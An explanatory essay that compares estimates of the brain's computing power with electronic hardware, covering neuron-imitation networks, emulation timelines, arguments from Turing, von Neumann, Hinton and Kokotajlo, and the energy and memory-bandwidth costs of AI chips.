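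Joseph Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 operations per second is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10 percent chance that it takes more than 10^21. He consulted more than 30 experts, but warned that those who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

The AI researcher Tim Dettmers made one of the higher estimates that Carlsmith lists, about 10^21, in 2015. Dettmers compared each neuron to a small image-recognition network, with dendrites acting as whole layers. He called his figure a lower bound because it left out most of what proteins and genes do. However, nearly all the computation in his estimate takes place in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. A few people born without a cerebellum have learned to walk and talk, though late and with difficulty, so his total is a poor guide to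 what intelligence requires.

### Microtubules and the limits of the retina

Paul Hughes's microtubule objection to Moravec leads to even higher figures. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) lists an estimate by the physicist Jack Tuszynski that treats the building blocks of microtubules as bits that can switch every nanosecond. Sandberg and Bostrom convert his estimate to 10^28 operations per second, while Carlsmith puts it at 10^21.

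Włodzisław Duch, in the 1998 commentary by Hanson and others, saw no evidence that microtubules compute anything. He pointed out that all animal and plant cells contain them, so they cannot explain why minds depend on brains in particular. He added that the Hodgkin–Huxley equations already describe neurons in a dish very well. Moravec replied that a functional estimate already includes every mechanism that matters, and his reply also applies to dendrites and proteins.

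This reply has two gaps. According to Carlsmith, some prominent kinds of computation in dendrites do not occur in the retina, so a figure based on the retina could miss them. It is also unclear how closely a program has to match the retina's output. Moravec's programs detected edges and motion. Some researchers have since trained artificial networks to predict the firing of individual output cells in the retina, and these networks need at least 10^7 operations per second for each cell. The million cells that feed the optic nerve would therefore need at least 10^13 operations per second, which is 10,000 times Moravec's figure.

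Models that need far less computation can be nearly as accurate, though. In 2016, the neuroscientist Markus Meister presented results in which a simple formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.8 with a retinal cell's response to a film. The cell's responses to repeated showings had a correlation of only 0.85 to 0.9 with each other, so no model could have done much better. The amount of computation the networks use is therefore weak evidence of how much the retina does.

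### An artificial network that imitates one neuron

The best evidence that single neurons are complicated comes from *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020). Beniaguev, Segev and London, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, measured how large an artificial network has to be to imitate one neuron. They used a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell, a common type of large neuron in the cortex, sent random patterns of spikes to its 1,278 simulated synapses, and recorded its voltage and output spikes. Then they trained artificial networks to predict both, millisecond by millisecond, from the incoming spikes alone.

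Imitating the neuron accurately took a network of seven layers with 128 units in each. Given one millisecond in which the cell fired and one in which it did not, the network could tell them apart about 99 percent of the time. It also accounted for 94.6 percent of the variation in the cell's voltage. The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives the necessary depth as five to eight layers. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, from the researchers' own institute, equates one cortical neuron with 600 to 900 standard artificial units.

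Most of this complexity came from one kind of channel, the NMDA receptor. It opens fully only when a chemical signal arrives while the membrane around it is already excited, so inputs that arrive close together strengthen each other. When the researchers removed these receptors from the model cell, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units was enough. In an earlier version of the preprint, Beniaguev and colleagues also imitated a much simpler model neuron, one without dendrites, and needed only one unit. This suggests that the depth of the network needed for the detailed cell reflects the cell's complexity, not just the training method.

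Carlsmith calculated that the seven-layer network performs about 2 × 10^10 operations per second. Replacing all 10^11 neurons with such networks would take 2 × 10^21 operations per second, which is 20 million times Moravec's figure for the whole brain. Carlsmith found this an interesting sign that matching the brain might take very high computing power, but weak evidence by itself.

One reason for doubt is that the network imitated a simulation, and nobody knows how faithful that simulation is to a living cell. The network's size is also only an upper limit, because a smaller network with a better design might do the same job. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* describes a later network of the same type with four layers, and notes that the original's accuracy had almost stopped improving by the fourth layer. In 2023 Aaron Spieler and colleagues matched the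 same simulated cell with a model built around slowly fading memories of past inputs. It has fewer than 10,000 parameters, while the seven-layer network has 9.2 million. At two operations per parameter in every millisecond, a whole brain of such models would need about 2 × 10^18 operations per second, about a thousandth of what the seven-layer networks would need.

The answer also depends on how exact the imitation has to be. *Dendrites and Efficiency* reports that in 2003 Panayiota Poirazi and Bartlett Mel needed only two layers to predict a pyramidal cell's behaviour. Their two-layer network explained 94 percent of the variation, compared with 82 percent for a single layer. But such early work predicted average firing rates and ignored the timing of single spikes. Carlsmith guessed that rates are enough in many parts of the brain, but not all. If he is right, much of the depth that Beniaguev's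 group found provides precision that the brain often does not use.

Even a perfect imitation of a neuron would not show what the neuron can do. Carlsmith points out that predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, even though a hurricane cannot do a supercomputer's work. Beniaguev's group proposed testing the neuron directly by teaching a real pyramidal cell a task that a seven-layer network can perform, such as recognizing handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that the brain's complexity must be matched closely, but the computer scientist Paul Christiano thought success very unlikely.

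According to *Dendrites and Efficiency*, experiments have shown that certain calcium channels make some dendrites respond most strongly to inputs that barely reach the threshold, and more weakly to larger ones. Such a dendrite can respond to either of two inputs but not to both together, which a single standard artificial unit cannot do. Two layers of standard units can, so on this evidence a neuron is equivalent to a handful of artificial units, far fewer than 600.

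### How far the date moves

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much computing power whole brain emulation would need at different levels of detail, after a workshop of invited experts in Oxford in 2007. At each level, they multiplied the number of things to keep track of by the operations each one needs per time step and by the number of time steps per second. Their dates are for when a $1 million computer would have that much power. The earlier date in each pair is based on computing power per dollar growing tenfold every 3.7 years, a rate estimated from supercomputer prices, and the later date is based on 6.4 years, the rate for ordinary computers.

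The last column applies Moravec's trend instead. If computing power doubles every year, each tenfold increase in the estimate for the brain adds 3.3 years to his forecast of 2040.

| Level of detail | Operations per second | Sandberg and Bostrom's earliest date | Moravec's 2040 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2008 or 2023 | 2043 |
| Spiking neurons and their connections | 10^18 | 2019 or 2042 | 2053 |
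| Electrical state of each small section of a neuron | 10^22 | 2033 or 2068 | 2067 |
| Concentrations of small molecules in each section | 10^25 | 2044 or 2087 | 2077 |
| States of protein complexes | 10^27 | 2052 or 2100 | 2083 |
| Random motion of single molecules | 10^43 | 2111 or 2201 | 2136 |

In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants thought the right level of detail lay somewhere between spiking neurons and concentrations of small molecules. On Moravec's trend, that moves the date from 2040 to between 2053 and 2077. The same trend reaches 10^17, the top of Carlsmith's range, in 2050 and Dettmers's 10^21 in 2063. Dettmers himself started from the fastest supercomputer of his day and its speed in practical work. He put the date at 2037 if computing power kept growing at its fastest rate, but thought a date after 2080 more realistic.

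These shifts may be too large for the lower estimates, because Moravec allowed more than a decade between the arrival of cheap hardware and that of intelligent robots. If his estimate of the brain's computing power were a thousand times too low, the hardware would arrive ten years later, but the robots would not necessarily be delayed.

The price trend matters much more for the higher estimates than it did for Moravec's. If a doubling takes two years, Dettmers's figure moves the forecast to about 2086. At the rates that AI Impacts observed in 2017, when a tenfold fall in price took 10 to 16 years, the extra factor of ten million would take 70 to 112 years. A large budget can make up part of the difference. Sandberg and Bostrom calculated that spending $1 billion on the computer instead of $1 million would bring their dates forward by 11 to 19 years.

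### Allen's complexity brake

None of these dates includes the time it takes to find out how the brain works. In 2011 the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *MIT Technology Review* that this would take far longer than Kurzweil expected. They described a "complexity brake", in which scientists need more specialized knowledge and more elaborate theories as they learn more about a natural system, so understanding does not speed up in the way that computers do. They thought the brain would be especially hard to understand because evolution has shaped each of its circuits for a particular purpose, whereas a computer's memory consists of billions of identical parts. A wiring diagram would not be enough, since researchers would also have to know what the circuits do and how they change.

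Kurzweil replied that the genome is too small to hold a separate design for each of the brain's circuits. He estimated that the human genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, roughly half of which concerns the brain. He concluded that the brain must consist largely of a limited number of patterns that repeat many times, and he thought engineers could cope with that much complexity.

Kurzweil's reply refutes the claim that evolution designed every circuit separately, but it does not show that researchers will find the design quickly. A short set of instructions can produce a complicated result. The genome also works only inside a living cell, which has the machinery to carry out its instructions, and the genome does not contain what a person learns after birth. Kurzweil's argument helps most if engineers can copy the brain's starting structure and let a machine learn the rest, as Bostrom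 proposed in 1998.

An experiment on a computer chip supports Allen. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor, the 6502, in which they could observe and alter every part. The methods revealed interesting patterns, but not how the chip processed information. If these methods fail on a simple chip with perfect data, better brain scans alone may not bring much understanding.

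Whether that delays human-level AI depends on whether anyone has to understand the brain first. Sandberg and Bostrom thought people could emulate a brain without understanding it. The builders would need a complete record of its parts and the rules by which each part affects its neighbours, but no theory of why the whole is intelligent. They would still have to measure how each part behaves, and the difficulty of doing so has held up emulation of the worm.

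Engineers have built AI systems by training artificial networks whose workings they find hard to explain, even though they can inspect every number inside them. The complexity brake therefore has less effect on training than on attempts to design an intelligent machine from a theory of the brain.

### Which details intelligence needs

The weak step in the argument is from the second premise to the conclusion. The brain's abilities may well depend on NMDA receptors, because that is how neurons work, but it does not follow that every machine with the same abilities needs NMDA receptors or a simulation of them.

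A locust, for example, jumps away when something is about to hit it, and one of its neurons helps detect the approaching object. Neuroscientists think that currents in this neuron's dendrites and cell body carry out a few mathematical operations, including a logarithm and a multiplication. The locust could die if those currents were disrupted, but a computer can calculate the logarithm and the product directly, without modeling the currents.

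The evidence is less clear-cut for a group of about 30 neurons that produce the rhythms of the stomach muscles in crabs and lobsters. Researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell circuit based on this group and found that very different settings of the cells and synapses could produce nearly the same rhythm. Much of the detail therefore seems not to matter for producing the rhythm. But Eve Marder, an expert on the circuit, told Carlsmith that some of the cells' mechanisms help the circuit switch smoothly between rhythms, which most models fail to reproduce. A simplified model can therefore match the behavior it was tested on but lack other abilities of the real circuit.

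Simple models of the brain have worked best for the senses and the control of muscles, where researchers can measure a circuit's inputs and outputs. This may be because these circuits are easy to study, or because they are simpler than the ones that reason and plan. If they are simpler, the models' success may not extend to reasoning and planning.

Physics gives a reason to discount the highest figures. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. Anders Sandberg calculated in 2016 that a brain running on 20 watts could therefore erase no more than about 1.6 × 10^22 bits a second. Carlsmith did not consider the argument conclusive, but he thought it unlikely that matching the brain takes more operations than this. Figures such as 10^25 or 10^43 describe the computing needed to simulate the brain's chemistry on a digital computer. The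 brain itself cannot be doing that much computing, just as a glass of water does not do the arithmetic needed to simulate its molecules.

Even a correct mechanistic estimate shows only how much computing power would be enough. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a bridge when the only known example is an old one. The number of bricks in the old bridge is certainly enough, but a better design might need far fewer. To show that a machine must have some detail of the brain, researchers would have to find a useful job that the detail does better than simpler parts can. Christiano doubted that anyone could do this even for the Hodgkin–Huxley model. He found it hard to name a single task for which that model is a useful building block because of a property that simpler units lack.

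## The case that fast circuits with exact memory need not match the brain

Carlsmith's comparison with an old bridge doesn't settle whether a better design exists. People who hold the different-hardware view think the speed and exact memory of electronic circuits make a better design possible.

### Turing, von Neumann and McCarthy

The idea is almost as old as the electronic computer. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing proposed the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. He expected that in about fifty years a computer with about 10^9 bits of storage would play so well that the average interrogator would have at most a 70 percent chance of being right after five minutes. Passing this test is a much easier target than human-level AI.

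Turing had a theoretical reason for ignoring the brain's structure. A digital computer is universal, meaning that it can imitate any machine that moves between distinct states, given the right program, enough storage and enough time. Charles Babbage had planned such a computer in the 1830s using only mechanical parts, so Turing thought it unimportant that brains and modern computers both run on electricity. He advised looking for "mathematical analogies of function" instead. But a universal computer may need vastly more steps than the machine it imitates.

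Turing had only rough figures for the storage, speed and programming work required. Estimates of the brain's storage ran from 10^10 to 10^15 bits. He favoured the low end and believed that the higher kinds of thinking used a very small part of it. By comparison, the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* came to 2 × 10^9 bits. The parts of a computer that corresponded to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, which he called a "margin of safety" that could cover losses of speed elsewhere. The remaining problem was programming. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty people would need fifty years to finish the job. To speed this up, he suggested writing a program like a child's mind and then teaching it.

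The margin of safety compares one component with one neuron and ignores how many there are of each. Eight years later, von Neumann (1958) took the numbers into account in *The Computer & the Brain*. He calculated that vacuum tubes and transistors were 10^4 to 10^5 times faster than neurons, while neurons were 10^8 to 10^9 times better in size and energy use. A large computer had 3,000 to 30,000 active parts, each able to act 10^6 to 10^7 times a second, for a total of at most 3 × 10^11 actions a second if they all worked constantly. The brain, by his count, had 10^10 neurons that could each act about a hundred times a second, for a total of 10^12. On these figures, the fastest machines of the 1950s did less in total than a brain. He added that synapses might be the right thing to count, which would raise the brain's total by another factor of 10 to 100.

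Von Neumann also warned against treating the speed of parts and the number of parts as interchangeable. Some steps need the results of earlier steps, so many slow parts cannot always replace a fast one. A machine that replaces a parallel device by doing one thing at a time needs more memory, because it has to store its intermediate results. He expected brains and computers to differ widely in how they organize their work.

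John McCarthy considered the computers of the 1970s powerful enough for human-level AI. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), he argued that whenever a program needs a lot of computation to do a task as well as a person, its designers do not understand the mental mechanisms that would do it efficiently. He gave no date for human-level AI because most researchers thought it required fundamental new ideas, and nobody can predict when those will come.

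Even Moravec accepted part of this argument. In the 1998 commentary by Hanson and others, he wrote that the brain is "stuck with shallow masses of very slow components", which limits the solutions open to it, while robots have fast serial processors. He therefore thought robots would do better with control and learning programs more specialized than neural networks. That guess now looks wrong, since most current AI systems are neural networks.

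### Fast circuits and long chains of steps

Bostrom's 2014 list of ten advantages of digital minds, which AI Impacts reprints, starts with speed. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs through about 2 billion cycles, a ratio of 10^7. A circuit that fast can stand in for ten million slow units by updating them in turn. It reads each unit's state from memory, works out the next state and writes it back. By the time the first unit is due to act again, the circuit has updated all ten million.

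If updating a neuron took only one tick, 10,000 such circuits could match the brain's 10^11 neurons. But each neuron has at least a thousand synapses. At one tick per synapse, updating 10^14 synapses 200 times a second would require ten million circuits.

Speed also matters for calculations that must be done one step at a time. If a calculation has a billion steps, and each needs the result of the one before, a 2-gigahertz circuit that completes one step per clock cycle finishes in half a second. A brain that manages about a hundred steps in sequence each second would need almost four months, and extra neurons would not help.

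The general rule is Amdahl's law, which Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, includes in a similar list. If a program can divide a fraction *f* of its work among *n* processors, it runs faster than on one processor by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*)

If 95 percent of a task can be split among processors, a thousand processors finish it just under 20 times as fast as one, and even a billion cannot reach 20 times. The same limit applies to neurons and modern computers. Sotala noted that recent gains in computing power had come mostly from adding processors. Such gains might let a machine consider more things at once without thinking any faster.

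Long calculations also need precision. According to von Neumann, neurons convey quantities by how often they fire, which is accurate to only two or three decimal places, while computers work to ten or twelve. Errors grow when later steps build on them. If each step enlarges the error by 10 percent, an error of one part in a thousand becomes as large as the quantity itself after about 73 steps, and an error of one part in 10^12 does so after about 290. Von Neumann concluded that the brain must rely on calculations with few steps in sequence. The retina, for instance, reorganizes the image in three steps.

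This part of the case applies only partly to present AI systems. Their chips do huge numbers of operations in parallel, often on 4-bit numbers, which are less precise than the signals von Neumann attributed to neurons. In these respects neural networks are closer to his picture of the brain than to his picture of a computer. Serial speed still matters, though. A language model produces each token from the ones before it, so writing out a long piece of reasoning takes a very long chain of dependent steps.

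### What exact memory allows

A program that searches for a proof or a good chess move follows one line of possibilities, records its position at each branch, and returns to exactly where it was if the line fails. Checking a long proof also depends on exact memory, because a single altered symbol can invalidate it. People do both poorly in their heads. Bostrom puts human working memory at four or five items.

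Turing gave a small example of how keeping a record shortens a search. Suppose someone wants a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. The only answer is 81. Guessing at random, with no record of earlier guesses, takes 149 tries on average. Using a record to avoid repeats cuts the average to 75. Turing still thought random search was better for a learning machine, because many different behaviours would satisfy its teacher. He pointed out that a systematic search is not possible in evolution, because nothing records which genetic combinations have already been tried.

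Storing partial results can reduce the number of steps by far more than a factor of two. For example, a street grid of 20 blocks by 20 has 137,846,528,820 routes from the north-west corner to the south-east corner that go only east or south, so counting them one by one takes more than 10^11 steps. A program can instead find the total with 400 additions by storing, for each crossing, the number of routes that lead there, which is the sum of the numbers for the crossings just north and just west of it.

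A patient person could do those 400 additions with pencil and paper. Writing gave people an exact memory thousands of years ago, and much of the intellectual work that defines human-level AI already depends on it. A computer's advantage is that it can read and write its memory at electronic speed.

### What one copy learns, every copy has

Exact memory also lets people copy a trained machine. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, thinks this is the main reason to expect digital systems to surpass brains. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023) calls digital computation "immortal" because the same model can run on any suitable machine, even after the machine that trained it is gone. Hardware that computed with the physical quirks of its own components could use much less power, but what it had learned would be lost when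 it broke. Hinton calls this "mortal" computation, and brains work this way. One person's synaptic strengths would be useless in another person's head, so a pupil has to learn by imitating the teacher, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process".

Identical digital networks can directly share what they learn. Suppose a thousand copies start with the same weights, and each trains on a different thousandth of the data. Each copy computes how its weights should change to reduce its errors. A program then averages these changes and applies the result to every copy, so they all learn from the whole dataset.

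Hinton says this method lets chatbots learn thousands of times more than any one person. The abstract of his 2025 lecture, on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* (2025) page, describes digital networks as "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information". These round figures are not measurements, but a person cannot pass on trillions of connection strengths by talking.

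The method works only between networks with the same layout. Bostrom notes that two AI systems of different design could not easily exchange memories, and that the first emulations of two people's brains could not do so at all. The saving is large between true copies. Sotala writes that a person needs two or three decades before doing productive work, and that raising a child in the United States cost more than $200,000 over 18 years. Every person has to start from the beginning, whereas a second copy of a trained program costs only the hardware to run it.

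Copying matters to the forecasts mainly because it means a machine does not have to learn as efficiently as a brain. An animal cannot use a learning method that requires a thousand lifetimes of experience, but a thousand copies of a machine can gather that experience in one lifetime, and all later copies benefit from it. Copying does not reduce the computation needed to run each machine, however, and training the first one may take an enormous amount.

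Some other items on the two lists, such as freedom from boredom and perfect cooperation between copies, would make a human-level machine more useful but would not help anyone build the first one. The ease of editing software would help, because engineers can change a program, test it and undo the change thousands of times, which neuroscientists cannot do with a living brain.

### Speed does not reduce the total work

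The number of operations a machine performs each second is the number of its working parts multiplied by how many times each one acts per second. Faster parts reduce the number of parts needed, but not the total number of operations. Ten million circuits that each handle 2 billion synapse updates a second perform 2 × 10^16 operations per second, the same as 10^14 synapses acting 200 times a second. The brain estimates of Moravec, Bostrom and Carlsmith are all totals of this kind. They already allow for fast transistors, so transistor speed alone is not a reason to lower them.

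The different-hardware view therefore needs a second premise, that some methods reach the same result with fewer operations. Speed and exact memory help to the extent that they make such methods possible, as in the street-grid example. Reliable components might also save some work because, as Bostrom points out, noisy parts have to represent each piece of information several times. A machine built from reliable parts could leave out much of this repetition.

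Arithmetic clearly supports the second premise. In one of Turing's sample questions, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and gets an answer after about 30 seconds. The answer is wrong by 100, presumably on purpose, since Turing thought that speed and accuracy in arithmetic would give a machine away. At Moravec's estimate of 10^14 operations per second, a brain performs 3 × 10^15 operations in that time. A processor can add the two numbers in one operation. Even if only a millionth of the brain works on the sum, it uses about 3 billion times as many operations as the processor.

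But addition has short, exact rules that people have known for centuries, and nobody has found comparable rules for recognizing a face or judging whether an excuse is plausible. The same caution applies to an example that Sotala takes from a report by scientific advisers to the US president. Computers solved a standard production-planning problem 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000, so the number of operations needed halved roughly once a year. This shows that large savings are possible when engineers can state a problem precisely, but it doesn't show whether the brain wastes operations on a similar scale.

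Chess is a more mixed case. Kasparov could have considered only a tiny fraction of the positions that Deep Blue examined. McCarthy said that such programs were "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding", and predicted that better understanding would lead to human-level programs that needed far less computation. He was right that far less would be enough. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate.

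The order of events is less favourable to McCarthy. In chess, the method that used more computation beat the world champion twelve years before the more efficient one arrived. Go was similar. In 2007 McCarthy blamed the weakness of Go programs on a missing mental mechanism, the ability to divide a position into parts and analyse each one separately. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best players in 2016, combined search with neural networks trained on millions of positions. If human-level AI follows the same pattern, the first system will use much more computation than necessary, and an estimate based on the brain could still be a reasonable guide to when it arrives.

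The second premise would weaken some brain estimates more than others. Mechanistic estimates don't account for better methods, so they could be far too high. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later raised this kind of objection to all forecasts based on biology. Moravec's estimate is less vulnerable because it comes from programs that ran on fast processors with exact memory, so it already includes whatever computation those advantages save in vision. A critic who wants to lower it has to argue that they save more in planning and reasoning than in vision. They may well do so, since evolution has refined vision for hundreds of millions of years and abstract reasoning for a much shorter time.

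A slower computer can also do the same work by taking longer. Suppose a human-level program needs 10^17 operations per second to keep up with a person. A machine that performs 10^14 operations per second could still run it if it had enough memory, but would take almost three years to do a day's work. A shortage of computing power may therefore make human-level AI too slow to be useful even when the program can still run.

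### How much a machine has to remember

Turing's other figure, 10^9 bits of storage, has some experimental support. In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), Thomas Landauer, a psychologist at Bell Communications Research, estimated the amount of information people retain. He worked from the rates at which people take information into long-term memory and lose it, and from how much information various memory tasks require. His estimates were around 10^9 bits, or 125 megabytes. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* argues for this approach over counting synapses, because having so many synapses does not show that they all add to the brain's memory.

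| Source of the figure | Bits | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | 10^9 | storage a machine needs to play the imitation game |
| Landauer, 1986 | about 10^9 | what an adult remembers |
| One byte for each of 10^14 synapses | 8 × 10^14 | the brain's storage capacity |
| von Neumann, 1958 | 2.8 × 10^20 | everything a nervous system takes in over 60 years |

Von Neumann's figure is so high because he assumed that nothing is truly forgotten. He multiplied 14 bits a second by 10^10 nerve cells and by the 2 × 10^9 seconds in 60 years.

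The storage capacity of language models falls between these extremes. In 2024 Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on invented biographies and found that the models could store about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, the 2.8 trillion parameters of Kimi K3 could hold up to 5.6 × 10^12 bits. That is less than a hundredth of the synaptic figure but several thousand times what Landauer's subjects remembered, which agrees with Hinton's remark that chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person.

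If Landauer was right, a model with half a billion parameters, each storing two bits, could hold as many facts as a person. At two operations per parameter for each token, a model of that size producing 50 tokens a second would need 5 × 10^10 operations per second, a two-thousandth of Moravec's figure for the brain.

However, language models with half a billion parameters reason much worse than models hundreds of times larger, so parameters evidently do more than store facts. Landauer similarly speculated that people can recall facts flexibly and creatively because they have far more storage hardware than the facts take up. If so, Turing's 10^9 bits would be too few for human-level AI, although a machine might still need less storage than the brain has.

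### Birds and aircraft

Defenders of the different-hardware view often point out that aircraft do not flap their wings. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, developed this comparison into a detailed argument in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021). He asks what the human brain would look like if a simple neural network ten times its size were enough for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on a very large scale. He answers that the brain would look just as it does now, so its complexity is almost no evidence that such AI is hard to build.

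He gives several reasons why evolution would produce a complicated brain even if a simple one could work:

- A brain ten times larger would use ten times as much energy, slow the animal down and make birth harder, so evolution favours clever ways of doing more with less tissue.
- An animal that had to learn everything would need a long childhood, during which it might be eaten, so evolution builds in instincts.
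- Evolution tests millions of individuals over millions of generations anyway, so refinements cost it little.
- Much of the brain's special structure may serve to make animals pursue survival and reproduction, and may add nothing to their intelligence.

Kokotajlo argues that more computing power makes the design problem easier, since a larger network with more training can succeed with a cruder design, and researchers can use the extra power to search for better designs. Stronger engines helped aircraft designers in the same way. But power does not solve every control problem. Kokotajlo's example is a hovering craft that relies on a low centre of gravity to stay upright, and such a craft would tip over.

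To test the comparison, Kokotajlo had an assistant collect figures on the power and weight of historical engines. As he had guessed before seeing the data, powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched bird muscle in power per kilogram. He concluded that the Wright brothers' insights and experiments decided who would fly first but not in which decade.

This result weakens the complexity-matching view, because engineers succeeded without feathers or flapping and before anyone understood how birds soar. But it supports the power-matching view at least as well as the different-hardware view. The Wright brothers ignored most of a bird's structure, yet they needed an engine about as good as a bird's muscles. Kokotajlo similarly sets his own milestone for AI at a network as large as the brain, trained for as long as a human lifetime.

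In Kokotajlo's view, a critic who names a property of the brain that machines lack must also argue that AI needs the property and that researchers will not find a way to supply it soon after they have enough computing power. His example is learning from little data. A machine that manages a company or designs new chips cannot make millions of expensive mistakes first, and if larger networks and decades of research have not made machines learn as quickly as people, a little more computing power may not do so either. He considered this a good form of argument but was not convinced that its premises were true.

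Flight is only one case, and others turned out differently. Nuclear fusion occurs naturally in stars, and physicists have long known that temperature and pressure are among the key variables. Experimental reactors became hotter than the centre of the Sun decades ago without becoming useful power stations, because hot plasma is hard to control and more heat does not make it easier to control. AI seems closer to flight, since extra computing power does help with design. But flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, while human-level intelligence has evolved only once, which suggests it may be harder to reach. Kokotajlo himself called the case of flight weak evidence and wanted someone to study many more inventions with natural counterparts.

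The comparison between aircraft and birds is weakest as an argument about human-level AI. Aircraft are much faster than birds and carry far heavier loads, but no aircraft can land on a twig, live on insects, heal a damaged wing and raise young. Engineers succeeded because they needed only some of what a bird can do. Transformative AI might likewise need only some human abilities, such as doing research, but human-level AI has to cover the full range of intellectual work, including whatever the brain does best.

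## The reply that some differences favour the brain

Bostrom's and Sotala's lists contain only the differences that favour machines, but brains have advantages too. They run on very little energy, store what they know where they use it, learn from few examples, and lose details that no longer matter. A critic can therefore agree that electronic hardware differs from the brain and still think the differences make human-level AI harder to build.

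### Energy

A brain uses about 20 watts, roughly a hundredth of what one Rubin chip draws. A chip running a language model uses much of its energy to move data. To send a bit, a circuit has to charge or discharge a wire, and longer wires take more energy. The wires inside an arithmetic circuit are microscopic, but the path to the memory stacks is millimetres long. Reading even a few memory cells also requires activating a whole row of them.

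Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, estimate that fetching 64 bits from ordinary external memory takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), compared with a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation. These figures describe an older generation of chips. Newer transistors have reduced the energy needed for arithmetic but have done little to reduce the energy needed to fetch data from memory, and *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) puts the ratio of memory energy to arithmetic energy at almost a thousand to one.

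The stacked memory on AI chips is more efficient. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) lists a stack that supplies 1,638 gigabytes a second and draws 40 watts. That is about 24 picojoules per byte, or 49 picojoules to fetch a 16-bit weight. A Rubin chip running at its rated speed on 16-bit numbers uses about half a picojoule per operation. Fetching a weight therefore takes around fifty times as much energy as the two operations that use it, multiplying by the weight and adding the result to a total.

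This is a problem for the idea that one fast circuit can do the work of millions of slow units by updating them in turn, because the circuit has to fetch the state of every unit. Fetching one byte for each of the brain's 10^14 synapses once a second would take about 2,400 watts, 120 times what the whole brain uses.

The brain's efficiency per operation depends on how many operations it performs, which nobody knows. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* assumes 10^18 operations a second, which makes the brain about 25,000 times as efficient as a Rubin chip. With Moravec's figure of 10^14, the brain is only 2.5 times as efficient.

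The table shows the electricity cost of matching the brain with Rubin chips at their rated speed. The price of 7 cents per kilowatt-hour and the doubling of the power to cover cooling and other equipment come from *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023).

| Brain estimate (operations per second) | Power drawn by the chips | Electricity per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 (Moravec) | 50 watts | less than 1 cent |
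| 10^15 (more likely than not enough, according to Carlsmith) | 500 watts | 7 cents |
| 10^17 (top of Carlsmith's range for synapses) | 50 kilowatts | $7 |
| 10^18 (*Data Gravity*) | 500 kilowatts | $70 |
| 10^21 (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's upper figure) | 500 megawatts | $70,000 |

Actual costs would be higher, since chips seldom reach their rated speed, but on the lower estimates the electricity still costs much less than a skilled person's wage. On the highest estimate it costs thousands of times more, but a machine that used $70,000 of electricity an hour could still be a human-level AI. The cost of electricity would then limit how many such machines people could run.

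Training also takes much more energy than a brain uses. Patel and Singh cite an estimate of 1,287 megawatt-hours for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, while a brain uses about 5 megawatt-hours in thirty years. But at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for GPT-3 cost only about $90,000, which OpenAI had to pay once.

### Fetching the weights

The separation of memory from arithmetic also costs time. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a simple formula for how long a chip takes to produce one token for each of its users. It is the larger of two times:

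- reading: bytes of weights ÷ bytes the memory delivers per second
- arithmetic: 2 × number of parameters × number of users ÷ operations per second

Suppose a model has 10^12 weights of one byte each, and a chip reads 8 × 10^12 bytes and performs 4 × 10^15 operations a second. This example is simplified, because a Rubin chip has room for less than a third of these weights. To generate each token for a single user, the chip makes one full pass through the model, which takes 125 milliseconds for reading the weights but only half a millisecond for the arithmetic. The chip can therefore generate only eight tokens a second, and its arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99 percent of the time. Each pass lasts 250 million cycles of a 2-gigahertz clock.

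*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* makes a similar point about the A100, an older NVIDIA chip where even reading from a small memory near the arithmetic circuits takes about 30 clock ticks. Real chips also fall short of their rated bandwidth. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) tested models of 7 to 8 billion parameters serving one user at a time. NVIDIA's small L4 chip reached 81 percent of its peak bandwidth. The H100 has eleven times the L4's peak bandwidth but reached only 27 percent of it, so it ran the models less than four times as fast.

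Engineers have several ways around the limit, the most important of which is *batching*. The chip reads each weight once and uses it for many users before fetching the next. In the example, reading and arithmetic take equally long with 250 users. The chip then produces 2,000 tokens a second for the same amount of reading, although each user still gets only eight. A brain cannot do this, because its synapses serve only one person. Keeping the weights in a separate memory slows each user's output but lets hundreds of users share the same weights.

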